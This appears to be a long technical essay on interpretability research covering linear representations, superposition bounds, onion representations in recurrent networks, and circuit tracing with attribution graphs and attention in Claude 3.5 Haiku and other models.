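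| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The layer's output weights multiply the first neuron's activation by 1 and the second's by −2, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream along some direction. Any later neuron can then read XOR with one weighted sum. XOR is therefore a linear feature at the layer's output, although at the input it was present only in the sense that $x$ and $y$ determine it.

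A neuron can therefore read only linear structure *in one step*. Converting anything else into linear form takes at least one more layer, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This limit may lead training to favour linear features, but it doesn't rule out other kinds.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the same arithmetic probably misled people. Researchers trained a transformer on records of Othello games, then trained linear probes to tell from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white stone. The probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When the researchers instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers.

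A stone is black if it is black's turn and the stone belongs to the player to move, or if it is white's turn and the stone belongs to the opponent. Colour is therefore the XOR of ownership and turn. If the network stores ownership and turn along separate directions, no linear probe can recover colour from them, even though together they determine it, so whether a representation counts as linear depends on which feature the researcher looks for.

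### The Invariant Subspace theorem

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture makes linear features necessary. They consider two linear maps on the residual stream. One is the unembedding, which turns the final vector into logits. The other is the part of an attention head that moves information once the attention pattern is fixed.

The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem concerns "communicable" features. A feature is communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and a fixed weighted sum of the linear map's outputs recovers its value in every context. According to the theorem, the part of the hidden state that carries such a feature lies in a subspace that depends on the feature and the model but not on the context.

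A weighted sum of a linear map's outputs is also a weighted sum of its inputs, so there is a single vector $w$ for which $w\cdot h$ gives the feature's value. If two contexts have the same value, they have the same $w\cdot h$, so the difference between their hidden states is perpendicular to $w$. For example, if $w = (1, 0)$, the feature's value is the first entry of $h$, and the map can use only that entry to recognise France. The states for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" must then have the same first entry but can differ by any amount in the second, as $(3, 7)$ and $(3, -2)$ do.

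The theorem is much weaker than its name suggests. A communicable feature is linearly decodable by definition, so the theorem assumes that a fixed weighted sum recovers the feature and concludes that what the sum recovers lies along fixed directions. It doesn't apply to XOR at the input of the MLP layer above, because XOR is not communicable there, even though the network goes on to compute and use it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a network linearly reads every feature it uses. Saurez and colleagues also say that features acting through attention patterns may not have the same invariance.

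Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses remainders. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. Saurez and colleagues replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP to see whether this structure would still appear. They also trained a linear probe on the same hidden states that the MLP received, without letting the probe's training affect the network.

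In the main example, the MLP output head reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, and the linear probe reached about 20 per cent. Guessing would give about 1 per cent, so the probe recovered some of the information the MLP head used, but missed most of it. The embeddings in this network had no circular structure. Some networks trained with other random seeds did form a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs.

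So a non-linear reader allows non-linear storage without requiring it. The case of a linear reader hardly needs an experiment, because if a network with a linear output layer answers correctly, a linear reader was evidently enough to extract the answer.

This makes strong claims about the middle of a transformer harder to defend. The final vector goes straight into a linear map, but a hidden state at layer 10 of 40 goes through thirty more layers of attention and MLPs before the output. Together, those layers can decode far more complex non-linear structure than the MLP head in the experiment can. The architecture would allow the network to store something at layer 10 in a form that takes two or three layers to decode.

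Saurez and colleagues also looked for linear features in existing language models. They reasoned that a word such as "mammal" should produce a hidden state pointing along the corresponding feature's direction, so they classified animals into six biological groups using only the class names. The best attention head in Llama-3-8B was right 84 per cent of the time. The best in GPT-2 Small was right 25 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 17. The Llama result is good evidence that some heads carry these features along shared directions, although picking the best of many heads inflates the score. It doesn't show that the architecture forced the model to represent the features this way.

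### Writing linearly and reading linearly

The one-step argument moves quickly from how a network stores a feature to whether the next layer can read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats these as separate questions. Linear representation concerns only storage, with each feature stored along a direction called its representation vector, $a_i$. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activations recovers the feature's strength $x_i$, to within some error.

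A small example shows that the vectors for writing and reading can differ. Let "cat" have the representation vector $(1, 0)$ and "happy" the vector $(1, 1)$. A text with cat at strength 3 and happy at strength 2 produces the activations

$$3\,(1,0) + 2\,(1,1) = (5, 2)$$

Taking the dot product with cat's own representation vector gives 5, which is wrong because part of "happy" points the same way. The probe $(1, -1)$ gives $5 - 2 = 3$, the correct strength of "cat", and the probe $(0, 1)$ gives 2 for "happy". Each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector, so the other feature doesn't affect its result. The two representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

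A transcoder reads with its encoder vectors and writes with its decoder vectors. Garg and colleagues say that a feature can have both a reading and a writing direction, though people have sometimes been unsure which is the "true" one. They construct an extreme case where every feature remains readable even though all the representation vectors point almost the same way and each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own representation vector. This can't happen if all the vectors have length close to 1, because each feature's two vectors then nearly coincide and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

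### How many dimensions linear reading needs

In the cat example, there were as many dimensions as features, so perfect probes existed. Under superposition, a probe also picks up interference, which is the last term here:

$$b_i\cdot h = x_i(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to keep the error below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for every feature on every allowed input. They write $d$ for the number of dimensions and $m$ for the number of features. An allowed input has at most $k$ active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

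If the decoder can be any procedure at all, older results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, give

$$d = O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

as sufficient. The $O$ means "at most a constant times". The decoder in this result searches for the smallest set of strengths that could have produced the activations, measured by the sum of their absolute values, and one weighted sum per feature can't do this.

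For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound:

$$d = O_\varepsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right) \text{ is enough}, \qquad d = \Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \text{ is necessary}$$

The $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times", and the subscript shows that the constant depends on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound assumes that $\varepsilon$ is not extremely small.

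The upper bound comes from the worst case, in which the overlaps of all $k$ active features with one probe push the reading in the same direction. Keeping each overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is then enough to keep the total below $\varepsilon$. Randomly chosen directions have overlaps below $\mu$ once $d$ is roughly $\log m/\mu^2$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives a $d$ of roughly $k^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$.

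The lower bound shows that no other arrangement of features does much better. If $d$ is too small, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Counting these pairs shows that some probe must get interference of that size from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input with only $k$ of those active produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

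Adding a threshold to each reader doesn't avoid the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same bound when features are either on or off and each reader can add a constant and apply a function that never decreases, such as the ReLU. Such a function can't reorder its inputs, so if its output separates texts with a feature from texts without it, the weighted sum it was applied to already separated them. The same limit applies to an encoder that takes a weighted sum and then applies one threshold, as in a basic transcoder.

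Both kinds of decoder allow an enormous number of features, because the number of dimensions $d$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of features $m$. They differ in how many features can be active at once. Doubling the number of active features $k$ roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading, but slightly less than doubles those needed by the unrestricted decoder. A network can therefore represent its features linearly, with enough dimensions for some decoder to recover them all, even though the next layer cannot read them in one step.

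### Typical inputs are easier

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, replies that the quadratic bound is too strict because it has to hold for every possible combination of $k$ features, including the worst, while a network mostly works on ordinary inputs. If the feature directions are random, much of the positive and negative interference cancels, so the typical total grows like $\sqrt{k}$, not $k$.

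A typical overlap in $d$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the worst case, $k$ overlaps add up to about $k/\sqrt{d}$, and keeping this below $\varepsilon$ requires $d$ to grow with $k^2$. When overlaps partly cancel, the total is about $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ needs to grow only with $k$. Vompa proves that $O_\varepsilon(k\log m)$ dimensions are enough for linear reading to succeed with high probability.

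| Reader | Inputs on which it must work | Sufficient dimensions, up to a constant | If $k$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any decoder | Every input with at most $k$ active features | $k\log(m/k)$ | Slightly less than double |
| One weighted sum per feature | Every input with at most $k$ active features | $k^2\log m$ | Four times |
| One weighted sum per feature | Most inputs, with random directions | $k\log m$ | Double |

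Vompa checked the calculation in simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. Where failures were rare, the estimated failure rate closely matched the observed one. But the simulations used random directions, and the proof assumes that directions are independent of which features occur and how strongly. Directions learned in training aren't random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may point in similar directions because they often occur together. The overlap then helps the network read both, but may cause trouble with "Christmas in July".

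I wouldn't choose between the bounds for a real language model without knowing how many features are active at once, and nobody has a reliable count. Vompa's result removes one reason to think that linear reading is hopelessly inefficient. But other researchers have proved that transformers can carry out iterative decoding over several layers, and Vompa points out that a model doing this could pack features more densely than a sparse autoencoder with a one-step encoder can recover. The proof is not evidence that trained transformers decode this way.

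### Products in attention and in gated neurons

Attention scores don't fit the one-step argument as stated. To decide how much position $t$ should take from position $t'$, an attention head compares a query vector from the first with a key vector from the second:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(W_Qh_t)\cdot(W_Kh_{t'})}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The query and key are each linear in the residual stream at their own position, but the score is their product. In terms of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. Each pair contributes the product of the two features' strengths times a fixed number. If every feature at both positions doubles in strength, the score quadruples.

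Many current models have a similar product in their MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that Llama 3 uses gated MLP layers, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. One gated neuron can therefore detect XOR. Let its first sum be $x + y$ and its second $2 - x - y$, where the 2 comes from a feature that is always on. The first sum is zero when neither feature is present, and the second is zero when both are, so the product is zero in both cases. It is positive when exactly one feature is present.

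The claim that later layers can read only linear structure in one step is right for plain neurons and for the information that attention moves, but too strict for attention scores and gated neurons, which multiply weighted sums together. Because these products are still built from weighted sums, features that lie along directions remain the easiest for them to use.

### Normalisation

Normalisation is also non-linear, but it barely weakens the argument. Saurez and colleagues describe how layer normalisation subtracts the average from each entry, which is a linear operation, then divides by one positive number, multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another learned constant. A feature's direction therefore becomes another fixed direction, whatever the context. The only exception is a direction whose entries are all equal, which the subtraction removes.

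The division also can't make a feature harder to tell apart from the others. Vompa notes that it scales the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Normalisation leaves a feature's direction the same, but the strength that later layers receive depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose a feature has strength 4 and a later neuron needs at least 1.5 to fire. If normalisation divides by 2, the neuron receives 2 and fires. If other features have made the stream larger and normalisation divides by 4, the neuron receives 1 and stays off.

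### Fewer neurons than features

Garg and colleagues raise another difficulty at the end of their paper. Even if a layer stores an exponential number of features, each readable by a single weighted sum, the next layer computes only one weighted sum per neuron. If there are many more features than neurons, having each neuron pick out one feature would leave many unread, so the layer must also be doing something else.

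Elhage and colleagues showed that their toy networks could compute absolute values in superposition, with the computations spread across shared neurons. From this they guessed that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones, in which each feature would have its own neuron. If they are right, a transcoder is an attempt to recover the larger network, which would explain why it needs more units than the layer it replaces.

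The one-step argument shows that a neuron *could* read any one linear feature. It takes a considerable extra assumption to conclude that the layer's actual computation splits into readings of single features, each followed by a threshold. A transcoder has many more thresholds than the original layer has neurons, and most of them correspond to no part of the original. Linear accessibility alone can't settle whether the original layer contains this larger network in some useful sense, which is a question of mechanistic faithfulness.

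### Onions in small recurrent networks

The clearest case of non-linear storage comes from a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another and keeps everything it remembers in a single hidden state. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, used the magnitude of what they stored to represent the token at each position, rather than giving each position its own directions.

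Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because any direction cuts through several layers. Decimal numbers give a rough idea of the difficulty. The number 37 stores a 3 and a 7 in one dimension at different scales. No fixed constant, multiplied or added, isolates the last digit of every two-digit number. To get the 7 from 37, you first have to work out that the tens digit is 3 and then subtract 30.

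The gates in these networks also begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. Reading linearly at each step therefore didn't force the networks to store information linearly. The networks ran a step of computation between output tokens, so they didn't have to read the whole sequence at once.

The larger networks, with 128, 512 or 1,024 dimensions, did learn a separate linear subspace for each position, although Csordás and colleagues add that these representations are also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. This is roughly what we would expect if linear storage is easier and networks use alternatives when dimensions are scarce. Large language models have many more dimensions, but also far more to store. Normalisation would not rule out onion-like mechanisms in a transformer either. It removes the vector's overall length but preserves the relative sizes of its parts, just as the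 two digits of 37 can still be worked out from 3.7.

### The hypothesis in 2026

Researchers call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis. Two surveys from 2026 treat it with some caution, and both distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds support for the weak version in linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. It lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including onions and features that need more than one dimension, and concludes that the hypothesis is "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

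Lee and colleagues are more critical. They found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. The counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

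Lee and colleagues also found that theory and experiment often concern different layers. The main mathematical results they review apply only to the last hidden state, just before the unembedding, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network. In one study of a 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Non-linear representations turned up most often at the last layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect them. One proposed explanation for linear features is that networks tend to represent information in ways that take little computation to retrieve. This is close to the one-step argument, but Lee and colleagues regard it as largely speculative.

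Training data also seems to matter. In some models, an approximately linear map takes the hidden state for a country to the hidden state for its capital. No such map worked for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned those facts well. The linear relations tended to appear where the two names often occurred together in the training data. The same architecture processes all these facts, so it can't alone explain why only some relations are linear.

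Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims linearity to specify the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data, and whether the claim concerns *formation* or *use*. A linear representation has formed if a weighted sum recovers the feature accurately enough on the chosen data. The network uses it if changing the representation changes the output in the corresponding way. A probe can succeed before the network has computed the feature, as when the sum of snout and fur passes for a dog-head detector.

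An edge in an attribution graph represents a hypothesis that later layers use a feature. To test it, a researcher has to change the feature's strength in the original network and check whether later activity changes as the virtual weight predicts.

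## Do the steps join into longer chains?

An edge in an attribution graph covers one step, between a feature that one layer writes and a feature that a later layer reads. Most behaviour that people want to explain takes several steps. When feature A raises feature B and B raises C, the steps compose if those two facts are enough to work out what a change in A does to C. If steps compose, researchers can combine findings about pairs of features into an account of the whole computation.

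In the local replacement model, the steps are guaranteed to join into chains, because each feature's input is a sum over earlier features and its output is a term in the sums of later ones. They aren't guaranteed to join this way in the original network. If a researcher suppresses feature A there, feature C may not react as the chain predicts, because A may affect C through a route that the transcoder failed to copy.

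### The circuit for 36+59

Addition is a good test case because people can check every feature completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted how active each feature was on each prompt. They corrected some of their labels after seeing the plots. For example, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 often came next when it was active in ordinary text. The plot showed that it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so they relabelled it "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit.

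On "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. Features for the two numbers (the operands) feed lookup features, which respond to particular combinations of operands, and these feed features for the sum. The work runs along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the size of the sum at different levels of precision. In simplified form:

| Stage | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | One is near 30, the other near 59 |
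| Lookup | _6 + _9 | Near 36 plus near 60 |
| Sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The two paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. Both paths are needed because ten numbers below 100 end in 5 and several numbers are close to 92, but only 95 meets both conditions.

No step in this account carries a 1 from the units to the tens, the method taught at school, because the rough size already includes the carry. But when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of operand, lookup and sum features as before, so the model's explanation gave the wrong chain of steps.

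### Why the sum needs a middle step

A network that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold needs some middle step, which the lookup features provide. The earlier example of a feature for sums to 5 is one case of a general rule that Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint.

Suppose a feature reads directly from features for the two operands. Its input before the threshold is then a contribution $u$ from the first number, a contribution $v$ from the second and a constant:

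$$h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

Take any two sums, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and exchange their second numbers. The total input stays the same:

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = u(x)+v(y)+u(z)+v(w)+2c = h(x,w) + h(z,y)$$

So if both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must as well, whatever the weights are.

The size path has the same problem. A feature for "near 92" should fire on 30+62 and on 62+30, so if it took its input directly from the operands, it would also have to fire on 30+30 or 62+62. A feature for "over 90" avoids this problem because it only needs a threshold on the sum.

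Lookup features satisfy the constraint. For example, a feature could receive an input of 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9, with a threshold of 1.5. It would fire on 36+59, where its input is 2, but not on 36+58 or 35+59, where its input is 1. A feature for sums ending in 5 can then take input from ten such lookups, from 0+5 to 9+6. Ameisen and colleagues found weights of this kind connecting "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features to features for saying a number that ends in 5.

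The constraint shows only that something must come between the operands and the sum. It doesn't have to be a lookup table, and Kantamneni and Tegmark have described the same task as movement along a helix. The constraint also depends on the contributions from the two numbers adding together. They do in the local replacement model, because attention stays frozen, but in the original network the attention patterns can change with the numbers.

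### Suppressing parts of the addition circuit

To test the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They set each feature in the group to the negative of its original activation, a stronger change than switching it off, and measured the effect on the later groups and the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit features of either operand suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left most of the size path unchanged. Suppressing the rough-size features of either operand did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed the "_6 + _9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5. The answers spread more widely when they suppressed the features for sums ending in 95.

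The individual answers are harder to interpret. The model confidently answered 98 with "_6" suppressed, and it answered 91 with "_9" suppressed. According to the graph, damage to the last-digit path should produce a wrong last digit in a number of about the right size. Both answers fit that, but the graph doesn't explain why the last digit was 8 in one case and 1 in the other. If the network put the remaining 9 in both places, that would explain the 98, since 9+9 ends in 8 and the size path supplies the 90. But the same reasoning predicts 92 instead of 91 in the second case, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numerology.

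The method also guarantees some of the agreement in these experiments. The researchers compute the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer and let the network compute the later layers. If attention is also frozen, the direct effect of feature A on feature B follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free", and the real test is whether B then changes C and the output as the graph predicts. In the addition case, the fall in the lookup features after suppressing "_6" is therefore weak evidence. The fall in the sum features and the changed answer are better evidence, because they depend on how the original network responds further along the chain.

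### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced a chain that involves less arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have inferred that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, the model reaches "Austin" both through Texas and by a shortcut that bypasses it. On the path through Texas, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas. These combine with features for saying a capital, which come from the word "capital" in the prompt, and together they promote "Austin". People grouped the features in each link of the diagram by hand. The "capital" group, for instance, includes features for the exact English word and others that also respond to its equivalents in several languages.

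When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but had little effect on the Texas features. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. So the Texas and "say a capital" inputs to "Austin" can be disturbed separately, as expected from the graph.

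They then tried to replace the middle step of the chain. They changed Dallas to Oakland in the prompt and identified a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Swapping features is a stronger test than suppressing them, because damage to any important part of a network can spoil an answer but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers inserted. The second step used a feature group from another prompt just as it had used the Texas features. Similar swaps worked with other places, but those outside the United States sometimes needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps don't establish how much of the original answer came through the Texas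 features and how much through the shortcut.

A much smaller open model, Gemma-2-2B, appears to use the same mixture. In the replications on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph in which the model first activates Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", again alongside direct paths from Dallas.

### How well the graph predicts effects in general

The researchers selected these cases from their successes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also tested chains that they had not selected for being interesting.

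They needed a measure of how much one feature should affect another through every path between them. They took the absolute values of the edges and rescaled them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total over all paths. If $M$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, $M^2$ contains the two-step paths, $M^3$ the three-step paths, and so on:

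$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas, Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", and Dallas supplies another 0.1 of the input to "Austin" through a direct edge. The influence of Dallas on "Austin" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence, which counts multi-step paths to the output, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. Counting multi-step paths therefore adds useful information about the original network, which it should not do if chains in the graph were unrelated to chains in the network.

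They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when they removed the first. The average rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72, where 1 means that the two orderings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features matter most to which others.

The figure is weaker evidence about exact effects. A rank correlation does not measure their size, and the influence measure uses absolute values, so it does not show whether one feature excites or inhibits another. The researchers also held the altered MLP outputs fixed over the first three layers from the source feature, so some direct effects on nearby features were close to guaranteed.

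### Errors grow along the chain

A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original network, then compare all the downstream effects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) says that perturbing the replacement should have the same effect as perturbing the original. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on their 18-layer model. They perturbed the residual stream at one token position, for instance by changing an earlier feature, and recorded how the activations at each later layer differed from an unperturbed run. They kept attention frozen in both models.

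One layer after the disturbance, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular directions. Across the kinds of disturbance, the largest transcoder scored between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, where a prediction of no change would score 1.

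The two figures fit together. If the predicted change has the right length, and the error is relative to the squared length of the actual change, then

$$\frac{\lVert \hat p - p\rVert^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2} = 2 - 2\cos\alpha = 2 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$$

where $p$ is the actual change, $\hat p$ the predicted one and $\alpha$ the angle between them. An angle with a cosine of 0.8 is about 37 degrees. These are averages, so the calculation is only a guide, but it suggests that a substantial error in direction is already present after one layer, even when the size is right.

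The discrepancies compound over more layers. Errors in direction grow gradually, but errors in size can become so large that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original network, a disturbance that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the number that normalisation divides by, which reduces what later layers receive. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it doesn't make this reduction.

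Larger transcoders didn't solve the problem. Their reconstructions were more accurate, but they predicted the direction of effects about as well as smaller ones or slightly worse, and they made larger errors in the size of those effects. Transcoders trained separately for each layer predicted direction about as well. Their errors were smaller one layer later, but built up slightly faster in the largest of these transcoders.

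These results are compatible with the successful case studies because the case studies used a weak test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They then checked whether later groups and the output moved in the expected direction, so a chain could pass even if every predicted magnitude was wrong. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level and that predictions get much worse many layers downstream.

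So the steps do join into longer chains, and the evidence supports predictions such as "Suppressing Dallas will weaken Texas and then Austin." But multiplying the weights along a long path doesn't give a reliable number, so a prediction such as "Reducing this feature by 10 per cent will lower that logit by 0.3" would need a separate test for each chain.

### Missing links and skipped links

Some chains stop before they reach the prompt. An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so its contribution can't be traced further back. The replacement score measures the extent of this problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes only through nodes other than error terms. A path with even one error term therefore adds nothing to the replacement score, though the completeness score gives it partial credit.

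If features supply 80 per cent of the input at each of three steps, only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) passes through features at all three. The example graph with a completeness score of 0.80 had a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the graph for the same prompt scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK*, which compares ways of dividing a budget of active features among the layers of a cross-layer transcoder, also found a larger difference in replacement scores. With 360 active features per token, sharing one budget across all layers scored 0.04 higher on replacement than giving each layer its own, but only 0.008 higher on completeness.

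Unusual prompts can leave no traceable chain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious code, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from.

Cross-layer transcoders keep more chains intact partly by making them shorter. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer.

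In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this interaction, so it removes more than repeats. If the same interaction occurs in the original network, the shorter chain reaches the right answer while leaving out steps that the network performs.

### When attention is the interesting part

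Even a graph without error terms can leave out the main step, because it treats attention patterns as fixed and so can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has edges from features for the first "Sally" to features that promote outputting it again. According to this graph, the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but the graph doesn't explain why attention went to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad". Earlier work on induction heads did explain this kind of choice. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and here "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt".

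Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from features on the "B" option. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is the only hard part of the question.

The interventions didn't expose the gap because the researchers froze attention in those too. Even if suppressing a feature would normally have changed the attention patterns, it couldn't do so in these experiments. The practice has also spread beyond language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* freezes attention patterns, and so does *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, networks used to generate images.

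### Tracing attention through features

Four months after the original method, Kamath and colleagues published a way to fill in much of this. They use the fact that an attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from the position that is looking (the query) and one from the position it might look at (the key). With directions $f_i$ and strengths $a_i$ for the query features, and $g_j$ and $b_j$ for the key features, the score is

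$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\,(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,g_j) \;+\; \text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Researchers can sort the pairs by size and see which combinations of features raised the score. Kamath and colleagues call these query–key (QK) attributions.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads matter for a given edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 20 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can pass through any one head or none at each layer, which gives 21⁵, or about four million, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then splits into a part from the MLP layer, a part that stays in the residual stream and a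 part from each head.

The missing chain for Aunt Sally has two stages. At the word "Sally", some heads attend to the title before the name, "Aunt", and copy that information forward, which gives "Sally" a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts.

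They had to intervene on between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to do this. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to features that mark a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Moving these features from option B to another option changed the model's answer. The chain is still incomplete at an earlier step. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error terms obscure the details.

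The method also revealed an unexpected chain. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, rather general features on the word "banana" lead to the answer, but different attention heads carry them. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced yellow features with red ones in the input to these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question, as one would naturally guess. The comparison takes place in the attention scores, so a graph with frozen attention patterns would have missed it.

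These repairs replace transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear. The strengths of these steps may hold only for the prompt at hand, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. Kamath and colleagues had also tried methods that keep transcoders, but errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

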